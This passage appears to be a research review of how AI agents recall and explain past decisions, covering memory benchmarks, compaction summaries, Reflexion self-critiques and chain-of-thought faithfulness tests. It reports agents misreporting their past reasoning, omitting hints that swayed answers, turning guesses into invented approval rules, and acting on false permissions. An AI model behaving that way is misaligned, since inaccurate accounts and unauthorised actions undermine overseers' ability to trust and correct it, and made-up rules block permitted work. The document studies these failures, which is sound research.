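### Records that the agent has but does not use

An agent can also fail when the record is complete and available. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave five open models a long list of keys and values. In one condition, the prompt named a key and the model had to report its value. In the other, the model first had to solve a maths problem whose answer was the key. All five did much worse in the second condition, even though they usually solved the problem. The researchers call this effect *lost in thought*.

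They then inserted the correct key, and the exact words that came before the value, into the models' reasoning. The models still often failed to copy the value correctly. A model explaining a past decision may therefore reason at length about the right log entry and then misreport it. The five models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects today's leading models.

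Whitecross and Rahimi address this by training models to quote from the context before they use it, with software that blocks any quotation that doesn't match the text exactly. This raised one model's score on such tasks from 23.0% to 97.6% in short contexts and from 7.5% to 86.3% in long ones. The software ensures that the quoted words appear in the text, but the model still has to choose a relevant passage.

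Some agents never look at the record. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 add a feature to a large software project. In one run, the memory already held four notes about relevant parts of the code, and the agent had working memory tools and instructions for using them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two other runs, Saha's software put notes into the context automatically, and the agent then also used the memory tools itself.

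One run in the key condition is too few to estimate a rate. The agent also completed the task without the notes by finding the same facts in the code, so ignoring them was not obviously a mistake. But code seldom contains the reason for a decision, and an agent that ignored its notes would have to guess it. A tester should therefore log whether the agent opened the memory, because if it didn't, its account did not come from the stored reason, even if the two match.

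### How close the benchmarks come to asking why

GPT-5.2 answered 80% of AMA-Bench's causal inference questions correctly, its highest score in any category. One question is why a keyword search failed to list projects in the right order for an agent that had to find the most popular ones on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The answer is that the search only matches text, while the ordering exists only on another page. This explains why the search failed, which can be learned from the log, but not why the agent chose to search. For their questions about real tasks, Zhao and colleagues used logs of actions and their results and required explicit evidence for every answer, which rules out most questions about unstated reasons.

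Other benchmarks come close to testing a model's account of its past reasoning. *EMBER-Bench* (2026), which tests memory in physical tasks recorded on video, gives a model the correct next action and has it choose which of four earlier events explains that action. One of the four is always right, so the model never has to say that the record gives no explanation. *EGOSTREAM* (2026), which uses first-person video, separates questions about causes and motivation from questions about what happened. The distinction is useful, but the motives are those of the people in the video, not the model's own.

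MedMemoryBench scores causes most strictly. For some questions, a system must connect three to five events in a patient's history, and the answer counts only if it includes every required event, links them correctly and leaves no gap in the chain. The best system scored 32%, and no system exceeded 16% once the researchers added irrelevant conversations. Scoring the links separately would also catch a false "because" between two true statements about the parsers. But these questions are about the course of a disease, so a system can infer some of the links from medical knowledge.

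Memory systems rarely store reasons. Stern and Nadel (2026), in *Drawing on Memory*, observe that current systems keep what they learned but discard when, where and why they learned it. They had an agent write a vivid scene for each stored fact. For a user who ran a charity race and raised money at a bake sale, the scene was a corkboard with a race number pinned beside a church bulletin. On 99 questions from a version of LongMemEval, the scenes raised accuracy from 53.5% to 73.7%, with the largest gains on questions about time. But the agent made up the scenes, and each is labeled as not being evidence, so while they may help an agent find a fact, they cannot show why anyone made a decision.

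None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can report why it made an earlier choice and abstain when the record gives no reason. A good test item would need three ingredients, which the parser project can illustrate:

1. **A recorded reason that is hard to guess.** A note says that the agent chose B because the client's scripts already read its output.
2. **A tempting false reason.** The log shows that A ran out of memory, but only on the day after the commit.
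3. **A matched version without the reason.** The tester deletes the note and every copy of it, and leaves everything else unchanged.

The correct answer then depends on the version:

| Answer | Reason recorded | Reason deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The client's scripts | Correct | Unsupported guess |
| The memory crash | Wrong | Wrong |
| The record does not say | Missed the reason | Correct |

The two versions should count as one item, which a model passes only if it gets both right. If the tester averaged the versions instead, a model that always abstains would score 50% despite passing no items. A model that finds the recorded reason 90% of the time but abstains in only 30% of the versions without one would average 60%, though it could pass at most 30% of the items.

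The tester could add a third version in which A crashes the day before the commit and no note gives a reason. The best answer would then give the crash as the reason but present it as an inference. This version would catch models that have merely learned to abstain whenever they find no explicit statement.

In *FM-Bench* (2026), an agent manages a simulated sports club for up to 20 years and starts every decision with no memory of earlier conversations. Its reasons survive only in a notebook it writes for itself, with entries such as "why I bought him". The software also keeps a complete log of the agent's actions, which the agent never sees. The benchmark measures how well the agent runs the club, but a tester could also use it to study the agent's accounts of its past reasoning by deleting the note about one player, leaving the note about another, and asking the agent why it bought each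 of them.

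## Agents that work from their own notes and summaries

When an agent works from its own notes, its earlier accounts become its record, so a false note can make a later false account look well supported. Compaction causes the same problem, because a model summarises a session and the agent then has only the summary to work from. In three studies from 2026, researchers still had the original sessions, so they could check what an agent had written about its past and see what it did next.

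### Self-critiques about the wrong task

Reflexion, a 2023 design, is meant to let an agent learn from failed attempts at a task. After each failure, the model writes a short critique of what went wrong, and the software adds it to the context for the next attempt. In *Honest Lying* (2026), Dixit, Kamal and Oates checked whether the critiques in existing logs of Reflexion agents were right. Their main source was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. The agent learns only whether it succeeded, but the simulation restates the task before every attempt.

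To find agents that had stopped learning, the researchers calculated a *reflection repetition rate* for each task:

RRR = critiques that nearly copy an earlier one ÷ (all critiques − 1)

Two critiques count as near copies if a program that compares strings gives them a similarity of at least 0.85 out of 1. The formula subtracts 1 from the number of critiques because the first has no earlier critique to match. If an agent writes five critiques and three are near copies of earlier ones, the RRR is 3/4, or 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a task "frozen" if its RRR is 0.5 or more.

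The agent, which ran on the now very old GPT-3.5, failed at least once on 50 tasks, and 16 of these were frozen. It needed an average of 7.6 attempts for the frozen tasks and 1.5 for the others. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because a task with a single failure has only one critique, which can't repeat an earlier one.

Dixit and colleagues count a critique as confabulated if it does not mention the task's object. None of the 121 critiques for the frozen tasks mentioned the correct object. In the mug task, all 14 critiques were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the agent had just read the correct task each time. In other tasks, the agent remembered the right destination but put the wrong object there.

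This crude string test counts a critique as confabulated if it correctly describes the failed step but leaves out the object, and passes one that names the mug but invents a reason for the failure. The test shows whether the agent was still working on the right task, which is a much lower standard than explaining the failure correctly.

The researchers then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It failed each of the other 14 tasks ten times in a row, so for most tasks the false critiques were not the only problem.

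The false critiques may not have been harmful overall. According to the paper's text, the agent with its original, false critiques solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but the paper's table lists between two and nine attempts for 12 of them. If the table is right, the agent did far better with those critiques than with no memory at all.

### Taking the failures from the log

Dixit and colleagues also tried giving part of the diagnosis to a small program, which searches the log for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent repeated. The program puts these in the prompt, and the model has to explain them and make a new plan. With this *programmatic extraction*, 134 of 156 critiques (86%) named the right object, the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks.

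The list of failures may not have made the difference. The new prompt also restated the task just above the list and told the model to name the exact objects from its log, and those two changes alone might have produced most of the correct mentions.

The researchers repeated the test with four frozen programming problems, for which their program extracted the failed check and the error message. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two on the first attempt and so wrote no critiques for them. For the other two, the RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The extraction didn't change the number of problems the agent solved, which was two of the four.

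Dixit and colleagues argue that agents invent diagnoses when they learn only that they failed. Only 17% of the programming problems were frozen, compared with 32% of the household tasks and 82% of tasks in a simulated online shop, where the agent also got no details. Their explanation is plausible, although the tasks differ in many other ways. The paper's figures for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, do not belong in the comparison. The "frozen rate" of 46% is the share of questions that the agent never got right in seven attempts, and the 0.059 listed as its average RRR is how often the agent corrected a wrong answer from one attempt to the next.

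GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its critiques without any extraction, so forgetting the task may be mainly a weakness of older models. But remembering the task was not enough to succeed, since GPT-4o-mini solved only two of the 16 tasks, the same number as GPT-3.5 with no memory.

Extracting lines from the log can record what happened but not why. In the parser example, a program could copy the line about A running out of memory into the notes, so later sessions wouldn't depend on the model's version of it. But no line in the log connects the crash to the choice of B, so a program that only copies lines can't record that connection.

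### One session, restarted just before compaction

The ALFWorld agents had already failed when they wrote their critiques. By contrast, Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied an agent that had found a good plan and then lost it through compaction. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model whose reasoning the researchers could read in full. Another model played the user, who wanted to copy text from the coding program Pi with the mouse without stray line breaks and spaces.

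After a long investigation, the agent found that an add-on could intercept Pi's own copy function, and it decided in its reasoning to build one. Its context filled up before it had written the code. After the compaction, it built a workaround instead and told the user, "The mouse-selection copy has no hook", meaning that an add-on could not intercept the copying.

Woolford and Suzuki restored the session and its files to the moment before the compaction and ran it forward many times. This is called a *fork*, because every run has the same past and a different continuation. The first thing to differ between the groups was the method of compaction:

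- **Pi's default** has the model write a summary under fixed headings. The model doesn't see its earlier reasoning when it does this.
- **pi-vcc** follows fixed rules and uses no model. It keeps the user's early requests, lists of files and the most recent part of the session, and drops most of what the agent wrote before that.
- **TC**, which Woolford designed, also follows fixed rules. It keeps everything the user and the agent wrote to each other word for word, shortens the agent's tool calls, and removes their results and the agent's reasoning. A note tells the agent what is missing and that its earlier statements are claims to check. The agent can also search the full session, including the reasoning.

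A run counted as keeping the plan if its final code intercepted Pi's own copy function. Three separate instances of Claude Opus scored each run from the code and the agent's last message, after the researchers removed words that could reveal the method. They agreed on every run. Four other models later repeated most of the scoring, and three of them reproduced every result. The fourth, GPT-6 Luna, often failed to find the code.

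| Model and method | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Qwen, no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen, TC | 24 of 35 |
| Qwen, TC without the note | 20 of 35 |
| Qwen, TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Qwen, Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| Qwen, pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, TC without access to earlier reasoning | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 |

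The uncompacted runs show that the agent had settled on the plan. In six of them, the agent raised the same doubts that ended many of the compacted runs, but resolved them within a few steps. TC kept the plan significantly more often than either alternative, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration.

TC differs from a summary in its wording, but also in having the note and the search tool. Removing the note made no significant difference, though the test could have detected only a large one. Without access to the earlier reasoning, TC still did significantly better than the two alternatives combined (25 of 70). The advantage therefore most likely comes from the verbatim prose, which all versions of TC keep. Pi-vcc also avoids a model-written summary but did no better than Pi's default, so avoiding one was not enough by itself.

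### Stated and implied traces of a decision

None of the three methods put the agent's decision into the new context, because the agent had stated it only in its reasoning. Woolford and Suzuki propose that a decision can survive compaction through two "carriers". One is the explicit statement of the decision, which an agent could recover here only by searching the old reasoning. The other is what the agent wrote and did because of the decision.

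For example, when the agent first had the idea of intercepting the copy function, it wrote in its visible text that it would check how add-ons connect to Pi's interface, then searched the code for that connection. Its written sentence suggests what the agent was trying to do without stating the plan. Of the 70 Qwen runs that used TC without access to the reasoning, 28 quoted or paraphrased this sentence after the compaction, and 21 of those (75%) kept the plan. Of the 42 runs that did neither, 19 (45%) kept it.

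Most agents went back to Pi's code after the compaction. Some concluded from the same lines that the plan would work, and others that it was impossible. Agents that had mentioned the plan before reading the main file kept it in 65 of 76 runs, while agents that read the file without having mentioned the plan kept it in 38 of 86. The researchers found these patterns by reading the runs afterwards, so the patterns don't prove that the traces caused the difference. Agents may mention a plan early because they are already likely to follow it.

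The explicit statement worked well when an agent retrieved it, but few agents did. Agents with the full version of TC made 37 searches, eight of them about the design or earlier decisions. Six of those eight returned the plan. Five of the six agents adopted it at once and kept it, while the sixth had searched late and stayed with another approach. Agents without the note also made 37 searches, but none were about the design, even though their tool could have returned the same reasoning. The note may have helped agents realise what to look for.

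A record that only implies a past reason can support an inference about it in the same way. If the parser agent had written "B should cope with the 2 GB file" just before the commit, the memory explanation would be much stronger, even though the note doesn't state the reason. A summary containing only "chose parser B" would omit that evidence.

### An open question that came back as a finding

Pi's default summaries also introduced errors. In 26 of the 35 summaries, the model wrote, without hedging, that an add-on could not intercept the copy function or reach what it needed to do so. The agent had concluded the opposite, but the model writing the summary had no access to that reasoning, so it reported an unfinished investigation as a negative result.

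Some agents then treated this result as something they had established themselves. One wrote that the add-on had no access to the relevant part of Pi and added, "Confirmed." Another wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API" for intercepting the copying. This is source confusion, like people's errors about where a memory came from. Checking the account against the summary gives the wrong answer, because the summary contains the claim and only the original session shows that it is false.

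In 31 of the 35 runs, the agents showed they knew they had a summary by mentioning compaction or treating their earlier work as something reported to them. Twelve agents questioned a particular claim and checked it, almost always one about trailing spaces that a quick test could settle. One agent named the summary as its source for the claim about the copy function but still reasoned from the claim as a fact. A heading that reads "summary" is evidently not enough, and a label on each claim might work better. TC's search tool labels its findings by source, but the experiment did not test those labels separately.

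Agents also overestimated how much they had recovered. One pi-vcc agent retrieved its old searches and file contents but not the conclusions it had drawn from them. It wrote "Now I have the complete context" and then built something else. Another acknowledged the gap but guessed at the conclusion, writing "the conclusion was probably...", although it could have looked it up.

It is less clear that the false verdicts caused agents to abandon the plan. In the Qwen runs, the summary's claim about the copy function had no clear relation to the outcome, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen steps. With GPT-6.1 Terra, 16 of the 20 summaries contained the conclusion that there was no supported way to intercept the copying. All 20 runs lost the plan, including the four without that conclusion, so the missing prose may have mattered more than the false claim.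 However, all 20 summaries presented the investigation as finished, which could also explain the result.

All of this comes from one session, which the researchers chose because compaction had visibly gone wrong in it. The 22 of 35 runs that lost the plan under Pi's default therefore don't measure how often summaries have this effect. Woolford also has a stake in TC, although the registered predictions and blind scoring reduce the risk of bias. In an earlier study that Woolford and Suzuki cite, TC's advantage in retaining facts and commitments shrank with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol. A run that lost the plan did not necessarily produce bad work, since a separate command for copying clean text is also a reasonable design.

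### Permissions that nobody gave

Chu (2026) measured how often summaries contain invented rules in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, using many artificial tasks instead of one real session. In each task, an agent has to update records, publish a report or change code. The software keeps a *ledger* of which actions are allowed, forbidden or need someone's approval, and logs every approval and withdrawal. At some point the agent writes a *handoff summary*, the software deletes the history, and a new instance of the model continues from the summary.

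Chu looked for two kinds of error. An unsupported restriction is a requirement that does not exist, such as needing approval to publish on an internal wiki when the ledger allows it. An unsupported authorisation is a permission the agent does not have. In one example, a summary included a manager's approval to rename a folder but left out his later withdrawal of it.

A simple program flagged suspicious summaries, and two instances of Claude Opus 5.5 read them. The table gives the share of summaries in which both found an error, on tasks that Chu had not used to develop the method:

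| Model that wrote the summaries | Summaries | Unsupported restrictions | Unsupported authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,126 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,076 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,130 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

These rates are probably too low because nobody read the summaries that the program did not flag. The AI readers may also have been too lenient. A human reader who checked 60 items from an earlier set agreed with the AI readers on six of the seven errors they had confirmed and found 12 more.

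### Removing one sentence and running the agent again

To find out whether the errors mattered, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and ran the next agent four times with the original summary, then four more times with the false sentences replaced by filler of about the same length. This is like changing the record and asking again, except that Chu measured what the agent did instead of what it said.

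For restrictions, the table counts runs in which the agent asked for approval at least once. For authorisations, it counts runs in which the agent did something it had no permission to do.

| Error and set of tasks | Original summary | False sentences replaced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions, development tasks | 251 of 256 | 151 of 256 | below 0.001 |
| Restrictions, new tasks (main planned test) | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 0.58 |
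| Restrictions, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 0.027 |
| Restrictions, later check | 118 of 136 | 107 of 136 | 0.11 |
| Authorisations, two sets combined | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 0.002 |
| Authorisations, later set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 0.63 |

The evidence that false restrictions changed behaviour on new tasks is weak. The large effect seen on the development tasks did not appear in the main planned test. The follow-up found a smaller effect, but it came mostly from Qwen3-8B and was no longer statistically significant when Chu left out either of two groups of that model's runs.

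One likely reason is that the new tasks produced a different kind of error. In the development tasks, agents mostly made up a requirement. In the new ones, an agent had often asked for approval to act on the wrong target, such as "release notes for version 4.2" instead of "release-notes". The system rejected the request, and the agent concluded that publishing needed approval. Deleting that conclusion doesn't tell the next agent the right target, so it still asks. When Chu replaced the false sentence with the true permission, including the target, agents made a request in only 43 of 148 runs in the main test.

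False authorisations were rarer but more dangerous. Agents in the two combined sets acted without permission in a fifth of runs when the false sentences were in place, and in none when they had the full history instead of a summary. But Chu decided to combine the sets after seeing the results, all the improvement came from one model, and the later set showed a smaller drop that could easily be due to chance. In the checks with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, no agent acted on a false authorisation in the original summary, but nearly all of those cases came from one task on which gpt-oss-20b also seldom acted.

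### From a guess to a rule

Chu then looked for the origin of the 64 restrictions from the development tasks. In 46 cases, the agent had already linked the action with approval in its earlier reasoning, often as a guess such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". In the summaries, these guesses became requirements.

The model did not always copy the guess, because in 29 of the 46 cases the software had removed the earlier reasoning before the model wrote the summary. In those cases, the model may have made the same guess again from the same instructions, or inferred it from what the agent had done since. People can also repeat an old decision without remembering it, by making the same choice again.

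The instructions for every task included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one telling the agent that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. The share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Chu had planned both tests in advance, and chance is very unlikely to explain either result. On the new tasks, agents asked for approvals they needed in 2,205 of 3,840 runs with the old sentence and 2,199 with the new one, so they did not simply stop asking.

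The new sentence gives agents a rule for deciding when approval is necessary, so its success doesn't prove that the old sentence caused the errors. The rule would also be unsafe where some requirements are not written down. Still, it prevented most of the false restrictions, so nobody had to search for those in a summary. A similar instruction for notes about decisions, which was not tested here, might be to give a reason only if the session states it and to mark any other reason as a guess.

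### Frequency, cause and harm

Of the three studies, only Chu's measures how often summaries contain invented claims without selecting cases that had gone wrong. Dixit and colleagues counted wrong critiques in tasks where the agent was repeating itself, and Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly summarised the same troubled session. Chu's rates cover only false statements about permissions, however, not other errors. Chu also cites an OpenAI report on summaries that two of its models wrote during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

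*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides wider evidence about unfinished questions that turn into findings. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length partway through, and let the agent continue. Across 12 models, the agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best model, Claude Opus 5. The agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed, which may have caused some of the failures.

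Chen and colleagues then checked the failures for "premature commitment", where the compressed history presents an open hypothesis as established. They found it in 56.7% of the cases where the agent stopped too early and 46.0% of the cases where it ran out of steps. The error that Woolford and Suzuki found in one session is therefore common among failures. But Chen and colleagues did not check the successful runs in the same way, so the error could be nearly as common there.

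Summaries seem to omit things much more often than they invent them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that discards earlier summaries instead of condensing them again.

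Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 19% of the users' instructions overall. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues did not count lost reasons. Reasons probably resemble the instructions that were lost most often, because an agent can keep working without either and can't recover either from the finished code.

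Woolford and Suzuki have the strongest evidence that the method of compaction changes what an agent does next, because everything before the fork was identical. But the compaction methods they compared differed in several ways at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim. Chu came closer to isolating it by replacing single sentences, and found clear effects on some tasks but not on others. Dixit and colleagues removed the whole memory, which can show that the memory was harmful but not which statement in it caused the harm.

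The harm also depends on what the agent can find elsewhere. Salle and colleagues compared five compaction methods on three demanding benchmarks, and none, including one that saved the full history to a file, beat the default summary. This is consistent with the advantage of verbatim records in Woolford and Suzuki's session, where the plan to intercept the copy function existed only in the conversation. In the benchmarks, the goal was fixed and the agent could reread its progress in files. Benchmarks also give credit for any solution that works, while the fork experiment counted a change of plan as a loss.

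Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. When compaction came later in a coding task, the agent succeeded more often, because more of its work was already in the files. In web searches, where the findings existed only in the conversation, the agent succeeded less often when compaction came later. They list earlier decisions and rejected alternatives among what an agent cannot recover directly from files. An agent could therefore finish a project from its summaries and still be unable to explain why it had chosen parser B. Explaining that choice would require the original session, so developers have a reason to keep it even if it doesn't improve the agent's benchmark scores.

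## Testing whether the stated reason influenced the decision

Suppose the parser agent wrote "A ran out of memory, so I'll use B" just before the commit. That sentence would fully support a later account that gave memory as the reason, but the user's template might still have decided the choice. To find out whether a reason had any influence, someone has to experiment on the decision or on new decisions of the same kind.

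Researchers have mostly run these tests on exam questions and other short tasks that they can repeat thousands of times. They usually collect the explanation with the answer, while everything the model read is still in its context. An account that a model writes weeks later from notes is unlikely to be more faithful.

### Reasons written to fit a choice already made

In one experiment, some of the stated reasons certainly had no influence on the decision. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) simulated groups of agents that decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. For each decision, a small model wrote an action and a one-sentence reason. The software then drew one of the two actions at random, using the probabilities the model assigned to them, rather than simply carrying out the written action.

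When the draw contradicted the reason, the software discarded the reason and, if other agents were supposed to see one, had the model write a new reason for the action drawn. This happened in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions with visible reasons. The model wrote a replacement in 11.0% of all decisions, and the remaining 16.2% had no reason.

The roughly 10,200 replacement reasons cannot have influenced the actions they explain, because the software had already drawn those actions. Each is a *post-hoc explanation*, generated by a separate computation after the decision. They still went into other agents' memories in the same format as the unchanged reasons, so an agent reading its memory could not tell which were replacements. The unchanged reasons may not be faithful either, since the software checked only that they agreed with the action.

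Random word sampling can have a similar effect without special software. If a model is almost evenly split between parsers A and B, information in the log may explain why both were likely, but only chance explains why it picked B this time.

### Planting an influence and looking for it in the explanation

A tester who plants an influence knows at least one real cause of the answer. The usual procedure has three steps:

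1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Ask again. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that hints swayed models' answers without appearing in the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint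 than when it mentioned it. Models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures from 2025 do not apply to reasoning models in general. The rate also depended on the hint. In a study Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

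Young counted keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. This gap matters for later accounts because a session that has only the answer may have a record of the stated reasons but not of the hint. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. Some of the gap may be due to length, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

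The rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a text "mentions" a hint. Young ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that suggested someone's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

### Leaving out one influence does not make the other reasons false

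Suppose the user mentions that a colleague likes parser B. The agent tests both parsers, parser A crashes, and the agent picks B and gives only the crash as its reason. If the colleague's opinion changed the agent's choice, the explanation is incomplete. A planted-hint test would score it as unfaithful, even though the crash may also have mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test confuses these two faults. They ran it on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then replaced each failed explanation with three dots and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one.

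They also examined whether a model that omits the hint once will mention it if it explains itself again. For this they calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled answers that follow the hint, c is the number of those that mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90% with 16 explanations, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra explanations hardly raised the percentage.

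Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. This is reasonable, but it does little to reassure a user who reads only one explanation. Faithful@16 is 84% even if only 10 of 100 answers mention the hint.

The three-dot test also has a limit. A hint can steer the reasoning, which then leads to the hinted answer, and Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this in reasoning that never mentioned the hint. The reasoning then did influence the answer, but a reader would still be wrong about why the reasoning went in that direction.

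### Editing the reasoning

The three-dot test is a variant of one that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023. They also cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it. If the answer stays the same after such damage, the reasoning probably did little to produce it. The reasoning mattered much more on some tasks than on others.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the idea to an agent based on GPT-4o. One model rewrites the first step of the agent's reasoning to contradict the original, and the agent continues from there. Another model then rates the similarity S of the old and new answers from 0 to 1:

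sensitivity = 1 − S(old answer, new answer)

A trial counts as a violation if a strong edit leaves the answer nearly the same. The violation rate was 96% for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one trial, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, and it gave almost the same answer as before (S = 0.97).

Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater", but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in later steps. An agent that rejects a false premise is reasoning well, and its original reasoning may also have influenced its decision. The amount of data is unclear too. The paper describes 500 queries but also an audit of 30 reasoning texts, and the three percentages cannot all come from 30 texts.

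A different problem affects studies that edit written reasoning and have a model read it. Many worked solutions to maths problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model can copy that line without using the steps above it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, solutions with errors in the last third. The errors lowered its accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, similar errors lowered it by only 4 points. Testing only the original format would have suggested that the last steps of the reasoning were crucial.

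Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the model's accuracy:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered more than the reasoning, but the effect faded in larger models. When the reasoning was correct and the answer line was wrong, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. Garcia also found that models rarely settled on an answer early while writing their own reasoning. The answer line's effect is therefore about how a model reads finished text, as a later session does when it reads its notes.

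Garcia recommends that researchers doing such studies measure how often the model is right without any reasoning, note where the text states the answer, and test errors at every position instead of only one. The first check would also help to interpret Project Ariadne, because GPT-4o can probably answer many general-knowledge questions without writing any reasoning.

### Changing the factor that the model named

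If a model says it rejected an option because something was missing, a tester can supply the missing thing and ask again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used this test with trivia questions. The model picked from several possible answers, such as films, each with a short profile. It then named another candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked.

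In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to say which film's director died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, and the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence about a Chilean football season, the model kept its original choice.

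An edit might affect the model's choice no matter whose profile it appears in, so Rastogi also added both sentences to the profile of a third candidate that the model had not mentioned. The table gives the number of pairs in which only one of the two edits made the model choose the candidate whose profile was edited. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons in the study.

| First edit and second edit | Only the first worked | Only the second worked | p-value |
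|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact and unrelated sentence, both at the rejected candidate | 25 | 7 | 0.021 |
| The same, with three other models | 10 | 6 | 1.00 |
| The same, with the original models and six candidates instead of four | 32 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated sentence at the rejected candidate and at the third one (six candidates) | 36 | 9 | 0.0008 |

The first row is evidence that the named fact mattered, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (25/7). But in roughly 350 of the row's approximately 380 pairs, the two sentences had the same effect. The result was also weaker where the two sentences read about equally naturally. Rastogi designed the study to detect a contrast between the two sentences at the third candidate, but that contrast was not significant with four candidates.

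The clearest result, in the last row, is unrelated to the stated reason. The rejected candidate was usually the model's second choice, so perhaps any change there could alter the decision. Without the control sentences, some of this effect would have looked like evidence for the model's explanation.

Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision. Comparing the reasons with the record is enough to reject some of them. About 32% of the specific complaints concerned a fact that was in the profile all along.

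The parser decision could be tested in a similar way. A tester would restore the session to the moment before the choice, as Woolford and Suzuki did with compaction, and run it 100 times with the crash and 100 times with a log in which A passes:

influence of the crash = share of runs that choose B with the crash − share that choose B without it

This test changes what the agent knew when it decided, unlike deleting the crash and asking for a new account. Suppose the agent chooses B in 90 runs with the crash and 40 without it. The crash then has a large influence on such decisions, but it may not have been decisive the first time, because the agent often chooses B without it. If the agent chooses B in 90 runs either way, the crash may have had no influence, or another reason, such as the template, may have been enough by itself.

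### Using the explanation to predict other decisions

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If an agent says that it rejected A because of memory, one would expect it to accept A for small files. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measure and applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

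1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, with at most two details changed.
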